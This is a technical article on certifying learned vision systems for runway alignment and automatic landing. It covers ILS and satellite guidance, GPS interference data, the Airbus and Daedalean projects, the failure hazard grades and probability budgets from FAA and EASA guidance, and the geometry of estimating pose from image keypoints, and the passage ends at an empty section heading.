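# Learned Vision for Runway Alignment and Landing Guidance: The Safety Evidence It Requires

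## Automatic landing today and what a camera would add

In an automatic landing, or autoland, the aircraft's control system flies the last part of the approach, the touchdown and often the run along the runway, while the pilots watch. Airliners have landed this way in passenger service since the 1960s, mostly in fog, and nearly always by following radio beams from the airfield. Since the late 2010s, several companies have tried guiding the aircraft with an onboard camera and a neural network that finds the runway in the camera's picture. From that picture, a computer can work out the aircraft's *pose*, the six numbers that describe its position and orientation relative to the runway. How accurate this estimate must be depends on what the landing requires at each moment and how much of that the existing instruments already supply.

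### One landing, from final approach to rollout

An airliner on final approach might descend through cloud at 140 knots (72 metres a second) on the usual three-degree slope. The crew or autopilot needs continuous measurements of how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the extended runway centreline and how far above or below the slope. At large airports the instrument landing system (ILS) supplies both. *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes its two radio signals, the localizer, which marks the centreline, and the glideslope, which marks the descent angle. Each transmitter radiates two overlapping lobes that carry different tones. The receiver picks up both tones equally when the aircraft is on the correct path. When it is off the path, one tone is stronger, and the difference gives the deviation.

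That deviation is an angle, so the same reading represents a larger distance in metres when the aircraft is farther away. Full deflection of the localizer needle corresponds to roughly 107 metres at the threshold, where the runway begins, and to about four times that ten kilometres farther out on a runway of ordinary length. The guidance therefore becomes more precise as the aircraft approaches and the requirements become stricter.

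At the decision height, the crew must see enough of the approach lights or the runway to continue. Otherwise they go around, climbing away to try again or divert. At a decision height of 200 feet, the aircraft is about 870 metres short of the threshold and will cross it in about twelve seconds.

Next comes the flare. An aircraft that followed the glideslope to the ground would hit it at about 12 feet a second, more than the 10 feet a second for which designers normally size an airliner's landing gear. So in the last 50 feet or so, the aircraft raises its nose and slows its descent to a few feet a second. The flare depends on height above the runway and how fast that height is shrinking. A radio altimeter (also called a radar altimeter) measures the height by sending radio waves to the ground and timing their return. Heading matters too, because in a crosswind the aircraft approaches with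 its nose pointed partly into the wind and has to swing into line with the runway just before the wheels touch. Position along the runway also starts to matter, because every second of floating above the surface uses up about 70 metres of runway.

The *rollout* is the run along the runway from touchdown down to taxi speed. Height no longer matters, but heading and cross-track error, the sideways distance from the runway centreline, still do. The margin is small. On a runway 45 metres wide, an airliner whose outer wheels are six metres from its own centreline has about 16 metres to spare on each side. The localizer, whose antenna stands beyond the far end of the runway, still gives the cross-track error.

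Inertial sensors work through all of these stages. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's motion, and a computer adds up the measurements to calculate position, speed and attitude. The sensors need no outside signal, so they keep working when one is lost. However, small measurement errors also add up, so the calculated position drifts. During a landing, it can fill a gap of seconds but cannot replace the ILS.

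Satellite navigation can also supply the approach path. An ordinary GPS position can be several metres wrong and comes without prompt warning of a faulty satellite, so two kinds of augmentation system provide corrections and warnings. A satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS) measures the errors with a wide network of ground stations and sends corrections and warnings to aircraft through geostationary satellites. It supports approaches down to a decision height of 200 feet at runways without their own landing transmitters. A ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) does the same from a station at the airport, and its most demanding version supports automatic landing in fog, though few airports have one.

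The category of a landing operation determines how low the aircraft may descend before the pilots see anything outside. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines the categories by decision height and runway visual range, which is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights.

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
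|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet (60 m) or more | at least 550 m |
| II | under 200 feet, but at least 100 feet (30 m) | at least 300 m |
| III | under 100 feet, or none | under 300 m; in Europe down to about 75 m |

A pilot usually finishes a Category I landing by hand, looking at the runway. In the lower part of Category III, there may be almost nothing to see before touchdown, so the automatic system has to complete the landing even if part of it fails on the way down. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists what this requires: duplicated flight computers, receivers, sensors and electrical supplies, with software that continuously compares them so that one can take over from another. Approval covers the aircraft, airport equipment, procedure and trained crew together, so an aircraft with autoland cannot use it in fog at just any runway.

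### Four ways for guidance to be good or bad

Engineers judge a landing aid by four qualities, one of which is accuracy. *Accuracy* is the size of the error in normal operation, commonly stated as the limit the error stays within 95% of the time. If the needle is centred but the wheels touch down four metres left of the centreline, those four metres are an accuracy error.

*Integrity* is the assurance that guidance is either correct within its limit or flagged in time as unusable. Suppose heavy snow in front of the glideslope antenna reflects the signal and tilts the path. A monitor on the airfield detects the shift and switches the transmitter off within seconds, and a warning flag appears in the cockpit. Integrity is maintained even though the guidance is lost. It would fail if the tilted path stayed on the air with no flag, because the crew would follow it down.

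*Continuity* is the probability that guidance, once begun, is not interrupted. If the instrument landing system (ILS) transmitter shuts down when an aircraft is at 150 feet in fog, the crew is correctly warned but must still abandon the landing. *Availability* is the share of time the guidance can be used. It falls when an airport takes its ILS out of service for maintenance, and if there is low cloud that morning, arriving flights divert.

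Integrity and continuity conflict. A monitor set to trip at the slightest irregularity protects integrity but reduces continuity, because it also trips when nothing is wrong. A camera system that rejects every doubtful image involves the same tradeoff.

A camera cannot provide reliable guidance in all weather. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article on the Swiss company Daedalean's aircraft-detection product, reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls, and that the company is working on infrared cameras in response. A visible-light camera captures roughly what a pilot sees, so it cannot replace a Category III ILS in the low visibility that Category III is designed for. The case for adding a camera rests on other benefits.

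### Why developers want vision

One reason is the large number of runways without landing transmitters. Airbus (2026) presents its current research as a way to bring autoland to airports that lack advanced ground infrastructure. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), a sponsored article about Daedalean, points out that business jets often use small airports with neither a control tower nor an ILS, and that fewer than 10% of the more than 5,000 public airports in the United States have a tower. (That is a count of towers. It does not show how many runways lack an ILS.)

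SBAS weakens this argument because it already guides aircraft down to 200 feet at runways with no transmitters, and the United States has several thousand such approaches. At these runways, a camera could add guidance for the last 200 feet and the rollout, or for the whole approach when the satellite signal fails.

Satellite signals now fail often. Jamming reduces continuity and availability because it covers the signal with noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing is worse because it compromises integrity, replacing the signal with a false one so that the receiver computes a wrong position. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, gathers data that aircraft record in flight. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) reports about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal over some 30.7 million flights between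 August 2021 and December 2025, though the 2025 figures are provisional. That is about one loss for every twenty flights, although a single flight may lose the signal several times. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) reports that IATA's estimate rose from 31 losses per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 59 in 2025.

GPS interference is concentrated in certain regions, so worldwide averages understate it there. Governments around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the region in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*, and Swedish authorities put the share for April at 27.4% of the region's flights. Counts based on pilots' reports will be too low, since the pilot reporting ratio was between 2.6% and 8.1% in monitoring data from ICAO's September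 workshop materials (ICAO, 2026).

The same material describes 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About three quarters were again broadcasting satisfactory position quality after leaving the area, but about a tenth were still broadcasting the lowest value, which carries no guarantee about position, when they reached oceanic airspace. A false signal can therefore disrupt an approach far from the transmitter. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes spoofed positions that also affected other aircraft systems, triggering "pull up" warnings at safe altitudes and disrupting clocks and weather radar.

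Interference with satellite navigation on 9 November 2026 showed the value of a second source of guidance. It lasted about twenty minutes and affected aircraft over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) puts the number at about 80, and IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts it at about 50. The interference disrupted satellite-based approaches to Schiphol, and seven arriving flights had trouble, but all seven landed safely with help from controllers and other navigation systems. The Belgian air navigation service observed that aircraft can switch to the ILS when this happens. They could not do so at a runway without an ILS. The case for a camera is strongest at such a runway when satellite navigation is unreliable and the air is clear enough for the camera to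 see through.

The last argument for adding a camera is that its errors have different causes from those of the other navigation sources. Reflections can bend an ILS beam, other transmitters can overpower satellite signals, and inertial positions drift. None of these affects a camera, but glare, haze, snow on the markings and roads that resemble runways can. If two sources each go wrong once in a thousand landings, both will be wrong on the same landing about once in a million, provided their errors are unrelated. That condition holds fairly well for a camera and an ILS receiver, but much less well for a camera and the pilot who is supposed to check it, because low sun or haze can cause both to fail at once.

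### What a trained neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. For a runway picture, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The first layer multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the results in many different combinations and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, and the last one produces, say, the positions of the runway's corners in the image. Engineers train the network on pictures for which they know the right answer, rather than writing rules for what a runway looks like. A program measures the error and repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

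Daedalean freezes its networks after training. Bas Gouverneur, its chief executive at the time, told AOPA that the same input will always give the same output, and the article concludes that the system is always predictable. That conclusion goes too far, because no two approaches produce the same picture, and repeatability on an old picture does not show what the network will do with a new one. Gouverneur also says that there are millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace their effect on the output. This conflicts with ordinary practice in aviation, where developers must connect each piece of software behaviour to a documented requirement, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

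### Where development stands

Airbus has the longest public record. Its project ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) began in June 2018 and ended two years later with what the company called a world first, the automatic taxiing, take-off and landing of a commercial aircraft by image recognition. ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020) reports more than 500 flights, of which about 450 gathered video for the algorithms and six tested autonomous flight, with five take-offs and landings each. Those thirty landings showed that landing by image recognition is possible, but they are very weak evidence of safety, since thirty landings without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

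DragonFly followed in November 2020 and aimed to automate emergency operations and help pilots, including during taxi. Tests in January 2023 covered obstacle alerts, speed control and taxi guidance to the runway. AviTrader (2023) reported that Airbus was starting a further project on computer vision for landing and taxiing. Optimate, which began in 2023, put the sensors and an A350 cockpit on a road vehicle. Airbus plans to finish that project with an automated gate-to-gate flight of an A350 test aircraft.

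The Vision Landing Application, which Airbus exhibited at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, draws on all of these. It analyses runway features in real time from onboard cameras, and Airbus describes the goal as "an additional and independent positioning source". Xataka makes clear that no aircraft landed at the exhibition, and Airbus calls the technology "far from commercial certification". In *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*, Matthieu Gallas, who leads Airbus's work on autonomy, told Wormald that the components include several types of camera, lidar (ranging by laser) and high-precision satellite positioning. He does not say whether the satellite position feeds the landing guidance or serves only to check it in trials. This matters because a system that needs satellites to find the runway is still vulnerable to jamming.

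Daedalean, founded in Zürich in 2016, came closer to a product but then stopped pursuing it. Its Visual Landing System was meant to help pilots of light aircraft and helicopters by detecting a runway from far off and giving the aircraft's position relative to it until touchdown. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) describes eight landings in Florida in one day in March 2021, some of them on runways that were not in the network's training data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied the system jointly with the company, and the resulting report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), remains one of the most detailed public accounts of such a design.

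In a roadmap published around 2022, Daedalean forecast certified landing guidance for pilots in 2023 and, in 2024, an upgrade that could control the aircraft directly in an emergency. The company missed both dates. By August 2025 its first candidate for approval was its traffic detector, and Gouverneur told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that he hoped for a certificate by the end of that year. Landing guidance was still in flight trials. A test helicopter flew a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite signals and used optical guidance to land. AIN notes that a printed tag similar to a QR code marked the landing sites in these tests, which is a far easier target than an unfamiliar runway.

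In January 2026 the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus promised to continue work for civil aviation, but its announcement focuses on interceptors, cruise missiles and navigation without satellites (Destinus, 2026). Gouverneur became the group's chief military programme officer. Destinus also described Daedalean's technology as "certified" but did not name a certificate.

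AOPA wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. Company announcements and press reports up to late 2026 mention no certified landing function based on learned vision, from Daedalean, Airbus or anyone else, although the regulators' own certificate lists would be stronger evidence. Garmin Autoland, which already lands light aircraft in emergencies, navigates by satellite and does not need learned vision. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European regulator's rules for AI in aircraft were still proposals in September 2026.

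## Which failures endanger the landing and how rare each must be

A company seeking approval for a camera-based landing system must start with a *functional hazard assessment*, a method aviation adopted decades before it used neural networks. Engineers list the system's functions and how each could fail, then grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the company must control development.

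### The grades and their numbers

The FAA's guidance on airliner systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, grades failures by severity. A *minor* failure slightly increases the crew's workload. A *major* failure significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A *hazardous* failure greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the crew so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people. A *catastrophic* failure kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

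Small aircraft have looser limits. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, issued in 2011 and still in force, sorts them into four classes. The table gives the highest acceptable probability per flight hour, where 10⁻³ is one in a thousand and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion. The letter after each probability is the *development assurance level*, which runs from D up to A and sets how thoroughly the company must check and document the design.

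| Aircraft | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb (2.7 tonnes) | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁴, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C |
| Over 6,000 lb | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁸, B |
| Commuter aircraft and airliners | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁹, A |

The limits for small aircraft come from accident history. In poor visibility, light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that such an aircraft has about ten different failures that could be catastrophic and divided this rate equally among them, so the limit for each is one per million flight hours. The airliner limit comes from a similar calculation, with a lower accident rate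 and about a hundred such failures.

These figures are guidelines. For the two rarest grades, the FAA's airliner guidance accepts a result up to three times the limit, but it also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability. Several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, which would be hard for two cameras that feed nearly the same picture to the same network.

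Aviation uses both a failure probability and a lettered assurance level because hardware and software fail differently. A radio receiver breaks at random, so engineers can measure how often it fails. A mistake in ordinary software is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise, so the assurance level calls for reviews and tests instead of a failure rate. A trained network is software and does not wear out, but it gives wrong answers for some fraction of new images, and engineers can estimate that fraction only by sampling. It therefore needs evidence of both how often it errs and how carefully the company developed it.

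### How Daedalean and the FAA graded a learned landing system

In their joint study from 2021, Daedalean / FAA's *VLS Project Report*, engineers applied the method to Daedalean's Visual Landing System (VLS). They gave it three functions: detecting a runway, providing guidance to it, and monitoring whether the system is working. They sorted its failures into five categories:

- *False runway.* The system tracks something that is not a runway. It compares what it finds with a runway database, so this can happen only close to a real runway.
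- *Missed runway.* The runway is in view and conditions are within the operating limits, but the system does not find it.
- *Track interruption.* The system loses the runway for a while. It extrapolates the aircraft's pose from earlier images and stops the guidance after a short period.
- *Late acquisition.* The system finds the runway, but too long after it came into view.
- *Incorrect guidance.* The error in the pose is larger than the requirement allows, or the system states an uncertainty too small to explain the error.

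The last category also includes outputs that overstate their own accuracy. A system that is eight metres off but reports that it is accurate to one metre has failed, even if the requirement would tolerate eight metres, because whatever receives the output will rely on it too much. The engineers also specified how to measure each category. One measure for incorrect guidance is the integrity risk, which is the probability that the output remains marked as valid while the error exceeds a set value. The hazard analysis does not set numerical targets for these measures.

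The study grades the failures for two uses. In the first, the system advises a pilot flying in daylight and clear weather. In the second, which the engineers included only as an example, it lands the aircraft with no pilot involved.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost, with or without a warning | Minor | Minor |
| False runway or missed runway | Minor | No grade |
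| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives false alarms | Minor | Minor |

The engineers derived assurance levels from these grades. When the system advises a pilot, detection needs level D, and guidance and monitoring need level C. For full autonomy, detection stays at level D, but guidance and monitoring need level A.

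Some of these results are open to question. In the pilot-assistance case, a false runway is minor because the display shows the pilot a small picture of what the system has found, and the pilot can see that it is not the runway. In an autonomous aircraft nobody looks at that picture, yet the table for autonomy has no entry for a false runway. Level D for detection is also hard to defend, because guidance works on the part of the image that detection cuts out. If detection picks the wrong object, guidance will lead the aircraft to it. Under normal practice, a function that can cause a catastrophic failure by itself needs level A too, unless something independent protects against its errors.

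The Daedalean / FAA table grades unannounced wrong guidance as major because it causes a large reduction in safety margins, wording that the FAA's airliner guidance uses for a hazardous failure. The grade depends heavily on the pilot, because the table assumes the crew will notice the problem by looking outside, even though it describes the guidance as something that "seems correct to the crew". That assumption is plausible in clear weather at 500 feet, where a pilot can see that the aircraft is pointing at the wrong place, but it is weaker for an error of a few metres just before touchdown.

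### How guidance could be lost or wrong without a warning

A *fault tree* starts from one failure and works down through the events that could cause it. The engineers drew two, both for failures that had occurred in their flight tests.

On the first test flight, the system temporarily stopped working during two approaches. The company had not yet built the monitor that would have reported this, so the engineers treated it as an unannounced loss of guidance. That failure occurs only when guidance stops and the warning function gives no warning. Guidance can stop because the camera's light sensor fails, the software fails to prepare the image for the network, or the system stops tracking the runway. Tracking stops if the detector loses the runway or the network misses it in several images in a row.

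On the second flight, which also had no monitor, an incorrect entry in the runway database made the guidance slightly wrong. The system estimates distance by comparing how large the runway appears with its dimensions in the database. If the database lists a runway as 45 metres wide when it is really 30, the system will estimate 1.5 times the true distance.

The fault tree for wrong guidance includes this cause and several others. The system may lock on to the wrong runway or to something that is not a runway, the crew may select the wrong runway, or the system may still be extrapolating because it has not established a track. Wrong database entries and wrong selections can occur even when the network works correctly, so testing the network alone cannot cover them. The tree has no separate branch for the error most typical of a learned system, in which the network detects the right runway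 but misplaces its edges. At most, a general entry for incorrect quantities covers this error. Neither tree contains probabilities, so they don't show how often these failures could occur.

### Why unannounced wrong guidance needs the most evidence

Wrong guidance without a warning is worse than lost guidance because the aircraft follows it, just as it would follow a glideslope signal at the wrong angle if no warning flag appeared. Similarly, for older instruments in a light aircraft flying in cloud, the FAA's guidance for small aircraft classifies the loss of all altitude information as hazardous, but a misleading altitude with no warning as catastrophic.

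In the autonomous case, wrong guidance is a minor failure if a higher-level system detects it and a catastrophic one if nothing does. For an airliner, the acceptable rate is one in a thousand flight hours for the minor failure and one in a billion for the catastrophic one. No realistic amount of flying could demonstrate the second rate directly, so designers rely on a monitor that catches most of the dangerous errors.

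The monitor then matters as much as the guidance. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and a failed warning to be extremely improbable, its term for 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It also treats loss of the warning as a separate failure, normally a major one. This is why monitoring has the same assurance level as guidance in the Daedalean study. The monitor must also not share the camera's weaknesses, because a second network trained on the same images may fail to recognise the same unusual runway.

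### What an automatic landing must achieve

Regulators also specify where the aircraft must touch down. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets Europe's rules in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). The US equivalent is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which replaced *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima for Takeoff, Landing* (1999) on 20 May 2026. Both agencies accept the probabilities per landing in the middle column below. The last column gives EASA's limits when one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its worst and the others vary normally.

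| Event at touchdown | Normal variation | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels touch less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wheels touch too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Landing load exceeds the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

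The 21-metre limit leaves the outer tyre about 1.5 metres inside the runway edge. The FAA applies the same limit and one-in-a-million probability to the whole rollout.

These limits allow touchdowns to vary only slightly. Suppose that touchdowns follow a bell curve centred on the runway, and that the outer wheels are six metres from the aircraft's centreline. The aircraft can then be 15 metres off before it exceeds the lateral limit. To keep all but one landing in a million within that distance, the standard deviation must be no more than about three metres, with the effects of wind, autopilot and navigation combined. Along the runway, if touchdowns centre on the middle of the 763-metre window, the standard deviation can be about 80 metres, or a little over one second of flight.

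EASA expects applicants to show this through simulation, backed by a flight programme that typically has about 100 landings. This approach works for conventional autoland because engineers have standard models of radio guidance errors. The FAA's new circular includes such a model for GBAS, the airport-based satellite augmentation system. The circular also allows a company to establish the flight path by sensing the runway's surface, lights or markings if the company can show that this is feasible, but it includes no error model for cameras.

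Failures have stricter limits than normal variation. Under the FAA's criteria, a malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a go-around must be extremely improbable if there is no warning. If a warning lets the pilot step in, the malfunction must be extremely remote, which corresponds to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

It is unclear which of these limits applies to a learned system. Suppose low sun causes a network to place the runway ten metres too far left, although every component is working as built. If that counts as normal variation, the landing as a whole may go outside its limits once in a million times. If it counts as an undetected malfunction, the limit is about a thousand times lower. The closest precedent is the FAA's rules for GBAS, under which an undetected guidance error must not prevent a safe landing or go-around unless the error is extremely improbable. By that standard,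 the misread image is a malfunction once the error is large enough to be dangerous, which seems the safer reading for a camera.

The new criteria also cast doubt on one severity grade in the Daedalean study. The engineers rated a loss of guidance that triggers a warning as minor in an autonomous aircraft, because the aircraft would have another way to land. But they did not distinguish between phases of flight, and that assumption may hold at 1,000 feet but not at 20 feet. For autoland designed to keep working after a failure, the FAA requires total loss below 200 feet to be extremely remote, even if the warning works.

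### How large an error is dangerous

Satellite approaches already have alert limits, the largest errors allowed without a warning. Annex 10, ICAO's standard for navigation signals, sets the lateral limit at 40 metres for approaches with precise vertical guidance. The vertical limit is 50 metres for the less demanding of these approaches and 35 metres for those that use SBAS, the wide-area augmentation system, to descend to 200 feet. For a Category I approach with GBAS, the vertical limit can be as low as 10 metres. The error may exceed its limit without a timely warning in no more than about two approaches in ten million. In flight, the receiver computes a bound on the error, called the *protection level*, and compares it with these limits.

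A camera that guides the aircraft to touchdown cannot use the same limits. A 40-metre sideways error would put the aircraft off a 45-metre-wide runway. On a three-degree slope, each metre of height error moves the point where the path meets the ground by 19 metres, so a 35-metre error moves it by about 670 metres. Approaches that use these limits are safe because the pilot can see the runway by 200 feet and correct the path.

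The FAA's rule for GBAS faults gives a way to estimate a suitable lateral limit for undetected camera errors. It requires that, for any error a fault causes, the chance of landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline not exceed 10⁻⁵. If wind and the autopilot scatter touchdowns with a standard deviation of two metres, the aircraft needs about 8.5 metres of its 15-metre margin to keep the chance that low. That leaves 6.5 metres for an undetected camera error, about a sixth of the satellite limit. This figure depends strongly on the assumed scatter, and falls to about two metres if the standard deviation is three metres.

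### One budget, from the landing to the camera

These limits make it possible to calculate how often the camera may be dangerously wrong. Take an airliner that lands itself by camera, with no pilot to correct it. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

1. A lateral error above 6.5 metres with no warning always causes a catastrophe. This is pessimistic, since many aircraft with a seven-metre error would still land on the runway.
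2. The average flight lasts one hour and ends in one landing. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour then becomes 10⁻⁹ per landing. With two-hour flights, it would be twice as high.
3. The camera and its network receive half of this allowance, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The other half covers the runway database, computers and autopilot. The equal split is a choice, and no rule requires it.
4. A monitor with separate sensors misses one dangerous camera error in a thousand, and its misses are unrelated to the camera's errors.

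Dividing the camera's allowance by the monitor's miss rate gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the camera must be dangerously wrong no more than about once in two million landings. The FAA's airliner guidance has similar arithmetic for hidden faults. A backup that is broken without anyone noticing for a thousandth of the time can be acceptable if the remaining part fails no more than about once in a million hours.

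The result changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Case | Limit per landing | Errors the monitor misses | Dangerous camera errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, autonomous | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million landings |
| Same, but 1% of camera errors also defeat the monitor | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 in 90 | 1 in 22 million |
| Light single-engine aircraft, autonomous | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
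| Light single-engine aircraft, advice to a pilot | 10⁻⁴ | no monitor | 1 in 20,000 |

Causes shared by the camera and its monitor have the largest effect on the airliner budget. If just one dangerous camera error in a hundred also defeats the monitor, the camera must make dangerous errors eleven times less often. The last row uses the Daedalean grade of major, so its figure already depends on the pilot noticing the error.

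An airliner takes about twenty seconds to descend from 200 feet to touchdown, so a receiver that breaks once in 100,000 hours has only about a 6-in-100-million chance of breaking in that time. The short exposure does not help a camera in the same way, because camera errors do not occur at random times. Low sun over the far end of the runway, for example, is in the camera's view just when the aircraft is landing towards it. Engineers therefore have to count these errors per landing, not per hour. They also cannot treat each image as an independent chance to be right, because the same glare may spoil every image on the approach.

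The budget covers only undetected errors. When the monitor detects an error, the aircraft loses its camera guidance. At the rate in the first row, this would happen about once in two million landings, which is about five times the limit of 10⁻⁷ for losing all guidance below 200 feet, even before counting false alarms. An airliner that has to complete its landing after a failure would therefore need another source of guidance ready to take over from the camera.

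## From camera image to position, heading and stated uncertainty

In the landing systems that researchers have described in most detail, the neural network only measures where parts of the runway appear in the image, and ordinary geometry converts those measurements into the aircraft's position and heading. This division helps the safety case because engineers can calculate how much an image error of a given size will change the estimated position and heading.

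### Finding the runway and cropping the picture

From a few kilometres away, a runway fills only a small part of a large image, so the system first has to find it. In Daedalean's Visual Landing System, as Balduzzi and colleagues describe it, the camera takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second. One neural network, the detector, draws a box around each runway it finds, and conventional tracking software follows the box from image to image. The system enlarges the box to three times its size, crops the image to the enlarged box and shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. Another network, the runway extractor, then measures the runway's outline in the crop.

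Shrinking the picture reduces computing time but discards detail. If the original box is 370 pixels across, each pixel of the small picture covers almost nine pixels of the camera image. The extractor then has to locate an edge to within about a ninth of a pixel in the small picture to be accurate to one camera pixel.

During the Florida flight tests, while the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the two ends of a runway. On two approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the intended one. The stated uncertainty of its estimates was so large that it correctly gave no guidance. But stated uncertainty is not a dependable defence against this mistake, because a clear view of the wrong parallel runway could produce a precise pose relative to that runway.

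### From image points to a pose

Light from each point on the runway travels in a nearly straight line through the lens to the sensor. If a point is *X* metres ahead of the camera, *Y* metres to the side and *Z* metres above or below it, it appears at these image coordinates, measured from the picture's centre:

*u* = *f* · *Y* / *X*  and  *v* = *f* · *Z* / *X*

Here *f* is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. Dividing by *X* makes distant objects look small.

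The *perspective-n-point problem* is to find the camera pose that would produce a given image, using *n* keypoints, such as the runway's corners, whose ground coordinates are known and whose positions in the image have been measured. Each keypoint gives two image coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, so at least three keypoints are needed, although three can leave more than one possible answer. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the number of unknowns.

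Because every measurement is slightly wrong, no pose fits all of them exactly. The computer therefore chooses the pose *p* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ [ (*u*ᵢ − *û*ᵢ(*p*))² + (*v*ᵢ − *v̂*ᵢ(*p*))² ] / *σ*ᵢ²

In this *weighted least-squares* formula, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the measured coordinates of keypoint *i*, and *û*ᵢ(*p*) and *v̂*ᵢ(*p*) are the coordinates it would have at pose *p*. The standard deviation *σ*ᵢ is the typical size of the measurement error, so a corner with an expected error of three pixels counts one ninth as much as one with an expected error of one pixel.

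The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) gives a version without that assumption, *r*(*p*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *r*(*p*). The vector *r* lists all the mismatches, and the *covariance matrix* *C* contains the variance of each error and how much each pair of errors varies together. In either version, the computer starts from a guess and improves it until the sum stops shrinking. This usually works if the camera views the runway from at least one degree above the ground. At lower angles, small image errors have large effects on the pose.

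### What one pixel is worth

A camera with a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres wide has a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. A runway 50 metres wide and 1 kilometre away therefore appears about 368 pixels wide. If the network places the whole runway one pixel too far to the side, the estimated position is wrong by about 0.14 metres. If its estimate of the runway's width in the image is off by one pixel, the estimated distance is wrong by about 2.7 metres.

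| Distance to threshold | Runway width in image | Sideways error from a one-pixel shift | Distance error from a one-pixel width error | Sideways offset that looks like one degree of yaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 123 pixels | 0.41 m | 24 m | 52 m |
| 1 km | 368 pixels | 0.14 m | 2.7 m | 17 m |
| 300 m | 1,225 pixels | 0.04 m | 0.24 m | 5 m |

The sideways error grows in proportion to the distance from the runway, while the error in estimating that distance grows with the square of the distance. The camera's position estimate therefore becomes more precise as the aircraft approaches, as ILS beam guidance does.

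The last column shows a more serious problem. At 1 kilometre, one degree of yaw (the direction of the aircraft's nose, left or right) moves the picture by about 128 pixels, the same as a sideways offset of about 17 metres. If the system used only the middle of the threshold, it could not distinguish an aircraft on the centreline with its nose one degree off from an aircraft 17 metres to one side. At touchdown, that offset would exceed the 15 metres that the landing criteria allow an airliner on a 45-metre runway.

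### Telling heading from sideways offset

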